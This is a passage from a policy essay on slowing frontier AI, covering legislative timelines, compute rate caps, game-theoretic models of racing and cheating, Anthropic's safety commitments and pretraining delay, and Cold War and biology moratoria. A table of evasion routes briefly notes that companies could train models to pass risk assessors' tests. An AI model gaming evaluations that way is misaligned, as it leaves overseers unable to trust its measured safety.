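
Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, about three months after the signing. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, about four months after the signing.

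| Measure | First public step to adoption | First public step to main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 39 months | 79 months |
| EU law postponing those duties | 8 months | Not applicable |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | 20 months | 23 months |
| California, SB 53 alone | 9 months | 12 months |
| White House Accord | 2 weeks | 3 to 4 months |

The accord was quick mostly because companies face no legal penalty for breaking it, so nobody had to win a vote, consult the public or defend the text in court. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, its minimum requirements would have been due on January 19, 2027, 12 days before the accord's. Once legislators agree to have binding rules, writing them need not take much longer than writing voluntary ones.

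Policies can also start quickly and finish slowly. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A year later, most of its 103 recommendations had made progress, but the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that work on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was still unfinished. The accord's first deadline is still weeks away, so nobody can yet say whether the companies will keep it.

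These durations show roughly what governments could do with different delays. Under Aguirre's proposed cap, the largest permitted calculation would take about four months, enough for an accord but not for any of the laws. The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would have covered SB 53 from its introduction until its first duties took effect. Two years would have covered both of California's attempts. The EU would have needed almost seven years to put the AI Act's high-risk rules in place.

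A rate cap has to become law before it gives anyone extra time. Legislators would have to define what counts as a system, choose a number and decide on exemptions. If that took 39 months, and software efficiency tripled each year, the number they started with would allow about 36 times as much useful work when the cap took effect as when they chose it. A legislature that wants a cap soon enough to matter would do better to pass a short law and let a regulator raise or lower the number.

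### Better rules or later ones

One argument that lawmakers would use extra time well is that several past bills improved during delays. The EU would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models if it had finished the AI Act in 18 months. California's governor consulted experts and then signed a bill that Anthropic supported, after Amodei had expressed mixed feelings about the first bill. The federal bill improved between June and July. In each case, people learned something during the delay from ChatGPT's release, experts or public comments, and changed the text.

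A skeptic can call the same history a retreat. California's law is narrower than the bill it replaced. The EU finished its Act and then postponed much of it, and Congress spent the summer producing bills it did not vote on. Companies also had more time to lobby, and some, including Anthropic, now write their own proposals. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the company's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise it.

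The evidence fits both accounts because they concern different things. With more time, lawmakers aimed their rules better but did not make them stricter, and in California they made them milder. Whether that counts as improvement depends on how dangerous AI is. A transparency law that passes does more good than an audit law that a governor vetoes, but it may not be enough if the danger is as great as many supporters of a slowdown believe.

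Lawmakers used time best when they had a text to work from and a reason to finish. SB 53's drafters had the experts' report to work from and the end of the legislative session as a deadline, and they finished in about three months. Europe's standards bodies had a deadline too, but when they missed it, the EU postponed the duties. A government that gains a year through a rate cap could guard against this by deciding beforehand what happens if the rules are late, for example by keeping the cap in place until they are ready. Companies that wanted the cap lifted would then have a reason to help finish the rules instead of delaying them.

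None of these cases happened during an AI slowdown. Lawmakers were writing about a technology that kept changing, and some of the delay came from having to start again. The EU, for example, had to reopen a half-finished text after ChatGPT came out. Under a strict cap, there would be fewer such surprises, so lawmakers might finish more legislation in the same number of months. But slower progress could make the subject seem less urgent. Amodei thinks policymakers are unusually open to action now because AI's power and risks have become so obvious.

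### Jobs, schools, courts and security

Amodei thinks AI may cause lasting job losses and that policy can help most by "buying us time". He suggests insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for retraining. These measures would slow the replacement of workers without slowing AI.

Workers have adapted slowly to earlier shocks. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that American towns whose industries had lost out to Chinese imports still had lower wages and higher unemployment at least ten years later. If AI displaces people on a similar scale, an extra year or two would cover only a small part of the adjustment. A cap on each system's speed might not help much either, because an employer could replace an office with many slow AI systems instead of a few fast ones.

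Schools change in step with the school year. England's government began a review of its national curriculum in July 2024 and plans to start teaching the new version in September 2028. AI could write the new textbooks in a week, but teachers would still need training, and a child who starts secondary school under the new curriculum takes five years to reach the main exams.

Courts have to decide when to trust evidence generated by AI. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary asked for comments on a proposed rule for such evidence, and changes to federal court rules usually take two to three years. Amodei wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. That right would be easier to uphold if models changed less often, because courts and public defenders could buy a system and learn to use it before officials had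 a better one.

AI can find a software flaw and write the repair in minutes, but a hospital has to schedule a time to install it. Larger security changes take far longer. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that quantum computers could not break. It published its first standards in 2024 and plans to retire the old methods by 2035. Extra time is very useful to people who have to replace old equipment, because they can't solve the problem by downloading software.

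Amodei fears that drug regulators will hold back AI's benefits. Approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he expects AI to overload the process with new candidates. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of some tests. If AI development slowed, agencies would have more time to decide this, and patients would lose less to approval delays when the new drugs came.

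### Social reform as the purpose of a pause

Some supporters of a pause think legal and political changes matter more than anything researchers could achieve. They would use the time to build ways for the public, rather than competition, to decide how fast AI develops and what people use it for. They also want new rights, such as the right to speak to a person when dealing with a large organization, to appeal a machine's decision to a human, and to be paid for data that companies use to train AI. They would stop development first and work out the details afterward.

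Reforms of this kind suit a rate cap because they need public debate and little computing. But a government can pass many of them without slowing AI. European data protection law, for example, has given people a right to human review of some automated decisions since 2018. The case for slowing down is stronger when it comes to the larger aim of deciding together how fast AI should advance, because competition may set the pace before the public has a chance to.

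The comparison with a fire is less helpful here because a pause meant to improve collective decisions has no obvious end. People who disagree about AI's place in society may disagree just as much after five years. Some critics who share these worries also think politicians win more support by promising a better future than by promising to stop a bad one.

### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would prefer slower AI. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Pew Research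 Center survey published that April, 58 percent of respondents were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 percent were more worried that it would go too far.

Three pollsters asked different questions, and all found large majorities favoring caution. The results suggest that a politician who votes to slow AI down has little to fear from the general public. All three polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they do not measure how those events changed opinion.

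The polls are much weaker evidence of whether a law will pass. More than three years after the YouGov poll, Congress was still arguing over its first major law on frontier AI. People who want slower AI may still vote on the cost of living, while AI companies care mostly about AI policy and lobby accordingly. The polls also didn't ask voters to choose between a rate cap, a waiting period and a ban on new data centers, or to say what they would give up for any of them.

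Amodei thinks much of the hostility to data centers is anxiety about the economy, which a cap might do little to relieve. Public support for a cap would also have to last, because each tightening would slow down AI that people had come to rely on since they were polled.

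## Whether competitors would spend the time preparing to race

A company that gains a year from a cap on compute can spend it studying the safety of its models or preparing to pull ahead when the cap ends. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, so each has to guess how the others will use the year. A company that does the safety work because it wrongly expects its competitors to do the same may lose the race.

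Competitors can use up the delay from a cap in three ways. Rivals outside the cap can catch up, companies under it can improve whatever it does not limit, and everyone can stockpile chips and make plans for when the cap ends.

Under a cap on operations per second, companies can still write better algorithms, collect better data and run more systems side by side. The cap even makes some of this work more valuable, because a company can no longer make up for wasteful software by using more chips to speed up a system. Its engineers would therefore concentrate on the improvements that reduce the cap's effect fastest.

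Stockpiling is hard to avoid too. Suppose two equal companies know when a cap on research compute will end, and one quadruples its chips before then while the other buys none. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the first company will do research twice as fast as the second once the cap ends. Neither wants to fall behind, so both quadruple their chips, and they resume the race evenly matched and twice as fast. Companies have less reason to stockpile if the cap has no end date and they believe it will last. They can use the extra chips for safety research while they wait.

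### How long a leader could wait

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks the rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

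Catching up takes longer than the lead because a follower makes much of its progress by copying, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the follower's speed as:

speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is how far behind it is, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by copying. Suppose copying provides 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops. Once the follower has closed half the gap, it gains only half as much from copying and moves at 60 percent of its original speed. Such a follower takes about twice the length of the lead to catch up, so a six-month lead gives a halted leader about a year. With Amodei's highest figure, a 12-month lead, the leader would have about two years, which is close to the extra time he hopes for.

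Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers the share from the AI Futures Project's two estimates, and the result varies widely across their range. If the lead is four months and catching up takes a year, copying must provide 94 percent of China's progress, compared with 58 percent if the lead is eight months.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at full speed with equally capable AI. The follower can get very close to a leader that moves at least that fast, but can never pass it.

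A fixed cap in FLOP/s is riskier, because the follower's chips keep multiplying while the leader's research compute stays the same. Extending Gan's equations to such a cap shows that the risk depends heavily on the cap's level. If American companies froze their research compute at its starting level, they would still finish first, after about 32 months. If they froze it at a quarter of that level, they would need 63 months to finish, and China would pass them after about two and a half years.

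An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Better security would add to this effect. Gan calculates that halving the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity would lengthen it to only 13.3. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and Chinese companies have started to fall behind as a result.

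### Why both companies prepare

A simple example shows why two companies might waste a delay that both wanted. Each can spend the time on safety or on preparing to race, and the numbers measure how much each company values the result.

| | B works on safety | B prepares to race |
|---|---|---|
| A works on safety | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A prepares to race | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

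If B works on safety, A gets 4 by preparing and 3 by working on safety. If B prepares, A gets 2 by preparing and 1 by working on safety. Whatever B does, A does better by preparing, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both prepare and get 2, although each would get 3 if both worked on safety.

Suppose that an inspector always catches a company that prepares to race, and a regulator imposes a penalty of 2. If its rival works on safety, a company now gets 2 from preparing, down from 4, and 3 from safety work. If its rival prepares, it gets 0 from preparing and 1 from safety work. Safety work is better in both cases, so both companies choose it and get 3, and neither is penalized.

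A penalty can deter companies from preparing even if the inspector misses some that do. Preparing raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever the other company does, so a penalty of 2 is enough if the inspector catches more than half of the companies that prepare, and a penalty of 10 is enough if the inspector catches more than a tenth. But the regulator has to act while the penalty still matters to the company. A company that is already far ahead may be able to ignore a fine or earn it back in a few weeks.

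The example also assumes that a company would enjoy winning a race against a careful rival. If its managers thought such a race might end in catastrophe, they might value winning at 2.5 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer safety work as long as the other did the same, and would prepare to race only if it expected the other to. Proof that the other was doing safety work could be enough to keep each company doing it, without any penalty. Many employees of AI companies say they would slow down if others did, which suggests that this version describes at least some of the people involved.

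Rewards can work as well as penalties. In the original example, a bonus of more than 1 for safety work would change both companies' choices. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is something like this. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

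Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but doubts that it outweighs the drawbacks. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and notes that a company in second place can also set an example.

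### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause AI development even if nobody else did. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason much like the table above. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that making promises alone made no sense "if competitors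 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND has described a level of security that would stop the most capable intelligence services from stealing a model. RAND considers this level currently impossible and thinks companies will probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

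Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone is close to a model powerful enough to roughly double the speed of AI progress, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors near that level have good safeguards, it will match them before continuing. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. With American companies only a few months apart, it may seldom be sure it is alone, and it can't confirm that rivals have good safeguards unless they share the evidence.

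The 14-day waiting period does not depend on anyone else. But it covers only models that the company decides advance the frontier, so the company could avoid the wait by calling a model a minor update. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) cites competition and pressure from investors as the reasons the period is shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei says the wait may grow.

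Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Lifland also wants a longer wait but thinks the short one would be useful practice.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with rough odds. If things go right about 80 percent of the time when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and 60 percent when another company does, Anthropic makes the outcome worse by stopping alone. But this calculation leaves out the purpose of SURA, which is to change what others do. Suppose a stop by Anthropic could shock governments into a general slowdown, after which things would go right 95 percent of the time. Stopping would then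 be the better bet if it had more than a 57 percent chance of producing that slowdown. Few people would put the chance that high, though nobody has tried such a stop.

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice so far is probably delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and the quality of its alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other projects. The Straits Times reports that it also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

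These are the best signs so far that a company under heavy competition can use a delay for its stated purpose. The count of 18,000 is little evidence of how serious the issues were, but engineers who are fixing them are not building the next model. Critics question how much Anthropic gave up. Lifland expects the delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only days, because the company's other research continues. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

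ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that a company can announce a short delay without scaring its investors. It also fits the critics' view that Anthropic gave up very little by delaying.

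### Rules that tie the time to a purpose

Competitors can't tell from an announcement how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks. Four proposed rules would let outsiders see more of what companies do with a delay, or limit how companies may use it.

| Rule | What someone must observe | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited disclosure of compute use | Every job on every chip, and its purpose | Leave chips out of the records, or label capability research as something else |
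| Compute floors, such as 25 percent for safety research | How the company divides its compute, and what safety research it publishes | Fill the quota with cheap experiments that teach nobody anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Records, staff and hardware inside the company | Keep sensitive projects away from the evaluators |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | The monthly chance of catastrophe | Choose lenient assessors, or train models to pass their tests |

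Disclosure supports most of the other measures. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job it runs, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and details such as the model and data involved. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company would publish the audited totals. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't draw a sharp line between the categories, so they would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This makes mislabeling harder, but under a limit on capability research it also discourages safety work that happens to make models more capable.

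Small deceptions might be worth the trouble. Suppose a company may use 15 percent of its compute for capability research and reports another 7 percent as idle. Secretly using the idle chips too would raise the research share to 22 percent and, under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, make the research about a fifth faster. An auditor could catch this by comparing the company's records with its electricity use, because chips draw much more power when in use. This check would not catch mislabeled research, which uses as much power as the work it is reported as.

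The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the work they do to meet a floor for safety research, so that auditors don't have to judge what counts as safety. A company that used this work to make better models would then be giving its competitors the methods. In the two-company example, this removes most of the reward for preparing alone. But Chinese companies could read the same publications, and some safety research also helps people build more capable AI. A company could also still meet the floor with pointless experiments, because requiring publication doesn't ensure that the work is useful.

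Embedded evaluators could notice this by questioning employees about their work and examining equipment by hand, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes for on-site inspectors. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, including METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from help from AI, ABC News reports. Outsiders with good access can therefore estimate how fast a company is moving, which anyone enforcing a slowdown needs to know. But they can look only where the company lets them, and they can't impose penalties themselves.

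A ceiling on risk gives companies the most freedom. They can meet it with any measure that makes their AI safer, such as agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. But nobody can observe a monthly chance of catastrophe directly. If an assessor estimates it at 1 percent and the true figure is 2 percent, the company could operate for years before anyone discovered the mistake, if anyone ever did. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the ceiling, warns that such subjective judgments leave more room for government incompetence or malice than counting chips does.

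Anthropic has already had trouble with much simpler judgments. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Slower development would help with that, but if a careful company can't tell whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold, a competitor will find it easy to argue for whichever answer suits it.

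Ceilings can also backfire if a rival keeps racing. When both countries race in Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone adopts a risk ceiling, its own AI becomes safer, but the chance of a global catastrophe rises to 97 percent. A rule that makes the leader's companies do research with older models raises the chance from 80 to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is very dangerous, and give the reckless follower time to catch up. Compute floors that leave 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety spread the delay more evenly and lower the chance to 41 percent. Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the final level of AI. The percentages depend on that and other invented inputs, but any rule that slows only one side, and does so late, would have the same timing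 problem, and a fixed rate cap also has most of its effect late.

### Why agreements become harder to check

If both countries slow down, neither gives up its position, but each has to watch for secret projects. Gan argues that this gets harder every month because companies keep adding chips. The follower's AI may be no closer to the leader's than when the agreement began, but the follower could catch up much faster if it cheated. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, compared with 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months after two.

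His game has the same structure as the two-company example. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time, the rival resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a chance *p* of discovery in time, a cheat can expect:

3.2 − 2.2 × *p*

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to 2.5, at a *p* of about 32 percent. So inspectors don't need to be especially good to deter cheating. But they have less and less time to reach that 32 percent, and better monitoring costs more.

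| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch the leader | Detections needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Under Gan's assumptions, the agreement is worth less to each country after month 18.9 than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so neither will keep paying for monitoring. They would pay until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if it cost twice as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last 10.9 months. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is supposed to last five years, which would require much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, much larger gains from cooperation, or slower growth in compute.

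Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also counts a country as having lost once its rival passes it, even briefly. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would resume on schedule and still reach the final level of AI first. An agreement could last longer if a temporary lead were worth little.

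The argument applies to a rate cap as well as a pause if countries are allowed to keep buying chips that they can't use at full speed. A limit on the number of chips would stop this source of erosion, though a secret project could still benefit from better algorithms. Companies under a rate cap already have working data centers and active research teams, so they could probably speed up sooner than companies coming out of a halt. This is an advantage because, in Gan's game, each month that a country needs to restart its research shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

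Closely matched countries have less time to react. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's basic cost the two countries would never reach an agreement. The same reasoning suggests that American companies, which are only a few months apart and have similar resources, would need to monitor each other especially closely.

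Detection deters cheating only if the cheater believes that the other side will respond. The results above assume that governments think a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If they thought the chance was 80 percent, as in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower could cheat without fear. The leader's threat to race becomes believable after about six months of safety research, when a race has become less deadly. At the basic monitoring cost, the agreement then works only until month 10.4. People who think a race would almost certainly be fatal therefore can't rely on the threat of one to enforce a slowdown, and need a different penalty, such as trade sanctions or the loss of chips.

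Countries can also make the agreement last longer by requiring safety research in it. Gan estimates that if the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors checked this along with the pause, the remaining risk of catastrophe over 36 months would fall by about a third. Keeping the agreement would then be worth more to both countries, cheating would be less tempting, and they would keep paying for inspections until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

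## What earlier pauses in science and arms were used for

Governments and scientists have stopped or limited dangerous work before, usually to give someone time to finish something. The same questions apply to each case: what the time was for, who was responsible for using it, whether rivals also had to stop, what ended the pause, and what people had gained by the end. The Cold War freeze on missile launchers deserves the closest look because it capped one quantity and left others unlimited, as a compute rate cap would.

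### A freeze on launchers but not on warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement in May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting to build new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles for five years. Each could add submarine missiles up to a ceiling if it scrapped older missiles. The agreement let both replace old missiles with better ones, and it did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, calls the agreement a "holding action" to provide time for further negotiations.

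By then American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States had been deploying these multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) since 1970, and the Soviet Union began in 1974.

| | 1972 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers, land and submarine | 1,710 | 1,710 | None |
| US warheads for those missiles | 7,320 | 8,937 | +22% |
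| Modern Soviet ICBMs | 1,293 | 1,416 | +10% |
| Warheads on those ICBMs | 1,293 | About 3,160 | +144% |
| All Soviet strategic warheads | 2,550 | 4,518 | +77% |

The American warhead figures add up two columns of the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*. The Soviet ICBM figures come from archive documents published in Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The fourth row multiplies the number of missiles of each type by the warheads each one carried, counting a cluster of warheads as one if they could not be aimed separately. The last row is from Norris and Cochran (1997), *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. Because the sources count differently, the table shows change over time more reliably than it shows which country was ahead. In June 1972, for example, a White House official put the totals at about 5,900 American and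 3,700 Soviet warheads.

In 1969 Gerard Smith, who later led the American negotiators, argued for a ban on MIRVs. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from that remark. Smith's agency predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on its largest missiles by 1978. The Soviet Union deployed its first such missiles in 1974.

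Both governments proposed limits on MIRVs during the talks, but each included terms the other would not accept. The White House also had reasons not to limit them. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the agreement confined competition to technology, where he thought America had a significant advantage. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office point out that the freeze interrupted Soviet programs but did not affect American work on MIRVs. They add that a new American submarine, missile and bomber would be nearly ready when the freeze ended, which would strengthen America's bargaining position in the next talks. The United States, at least, therefore planned from the start to use the time both to negotiate and to prepare to race.

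Senior officials worked on the negotiations in a committee chaired by Kissinger, the Verification Panel, and delegations began meeting in Geneva in November 1972. But American officials took a long time to agree among themselves. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's own account, describes a dispute between the defense secretary, who wanted to limit the weight that Soviet missiles could carry, and Kissinger, who preferred to bargain over numbers of launchers and warheads. By the time the two countries settled on a tentative ceiling of 1,320 MIRV launchers each, in November 1974, both were deploying MIRVs.

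The freeze expired in October 1977 with nothing to replace it, although both governments said they would keep observing it. They signed SALT II in 1979, seven years after the interim agreement, but the US Senate never approved it. By the end of 1979 the Soviet Union had about 6,700 strategic warheads, 2.6 times as many as in 1972.

The negotiators had tried to give themselves a deadline. In 1972 the American delegation declared that if there was no fuller agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty the two countries signed that year to limit missile defenses. The deadline passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. Leaving would also have hurt American interests, so the threat did little to speed up the negotiations.

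### Whether the freeze did any good

Kieninger thinks SALT I spurred the arms race, and according to the Pentagon's history, leaving MIRVs unlimited made it worse. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. The arms control writer Michael Krepon, who quotes him on Arms Control Wonk (2016), doesn't accept the excuse and argues that every key participant knew what would follow.

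The best defense of the freeze compares it with what would have happened without it, rather than with the situation in 1972. The strategist William Van Cleave described this argument in congressional testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). During the talks, the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year. At that pace, it would have added 1,000 missiles in five years, or 6,000 warheads if each missile carried six.

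The Soviet Union might well not have kept up that pace. Podvig counts 1,254 modern ICBMs in 1970, 1,308 in 1971 and 1,293 in 1972, so deployment had already leveled off, though more silos were under construction. Kissinger's office conceded that the Soviets perhaps did not intend to go higher. The freeze probably prevented some launchers, though the number is unknown.

It also left each side guessing about whatever it did not limit. American satellites could count silos, so American intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles well, but it was much worse at judging their quality. Analysts believed that the improved missiles the Soviets began testing in 1977 would typically land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, but in Soviet tests the figure was 350 to 430 meters. Podvig calculates that the Soviet ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched what US intelligence thought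 it had been a decade earlier. Fear of that ability helped justify a large American buildup in the 1980s.

Inspectors enforcing a rate cap could face the same difficulty. They could count chips and measure FLOP/s, but they would find it much harder to tell how far a rival's algorithms had improved. A government that assumed the worst might prepare to race even if its rival was not doing so.

### Three years without nuclear tests

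By early November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, just as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt and then extended it, but from January 1960 he promised only to give notice before resuming tests. France took no part and exploded its first bomb that February.

Diplomats from the three countries were meant to use the time to write a treaty. They got stuck on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and on how many inspections each country would allow on its soil. The American government responded with Project Vela, a research program that funded new seismology and a worldwide network of instruments, so scientists had money and time to work on the detection problem.

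The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded its first bomb on September 1. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. A series that large takes more than two days to organize, so Soviet engineers must have prepared for it while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place.

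His point matters for any pause between rivals, because the side that can order its scientists to stay ready loses less by stopping. But the Americans had kept working too. At Los Alamos, physicists ran experiments with almost no nuclear yield to check that warheads could not go off by accident.

Critics thought the 34-month moratorium gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Defenders can point out that the three countries added no fallout to the atmosphere during it, and that they signed a partial ban in August 1963. The ban ended their tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspections. Testing continued underground, where they still disagreed about inspections. The moratorium alone did not produce the treaty, since it had collapsed two years earlier and the Cuban missile crisis came in between. But the diplomats of 1963 already knew which kinds of test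 they could agree to ban, and they finished negotiating in under two weeks.

### Biologists wait for safety rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers and worked out how to contain them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

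Berg and two colleagues organized the conference, which met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and others. They agreed to match laboratory precautions to the danger of each type of experiment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones, and this agreement ended the general moratorium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for medical research, turned the approach into official guidelines in June 1976. By then, biologists had also bred weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

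Researchers kept competing during those months. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of the inventors helped found the company Genentech in 1976. The moratorium covered experiments but not patents, so here too some of the competition moved to an activity that was still allowed. Patenting did much less harm than MIRVs, because a patent application couldn't release a dangerous organism.

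*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. James Watson later regretted signing the letter that called for the pause. Later experiments suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. Other critics think the organizers of the Asilomar conference made their task manageable by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

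In 1974 nobody knew whether the danger was small, and the scientists lost only months working out how to do the experiments they needed to find out. It is fair to call that time well used, even if the danger was always small and the moratorium prevented little harm.

### A pause in funding for research on dangerous viruses

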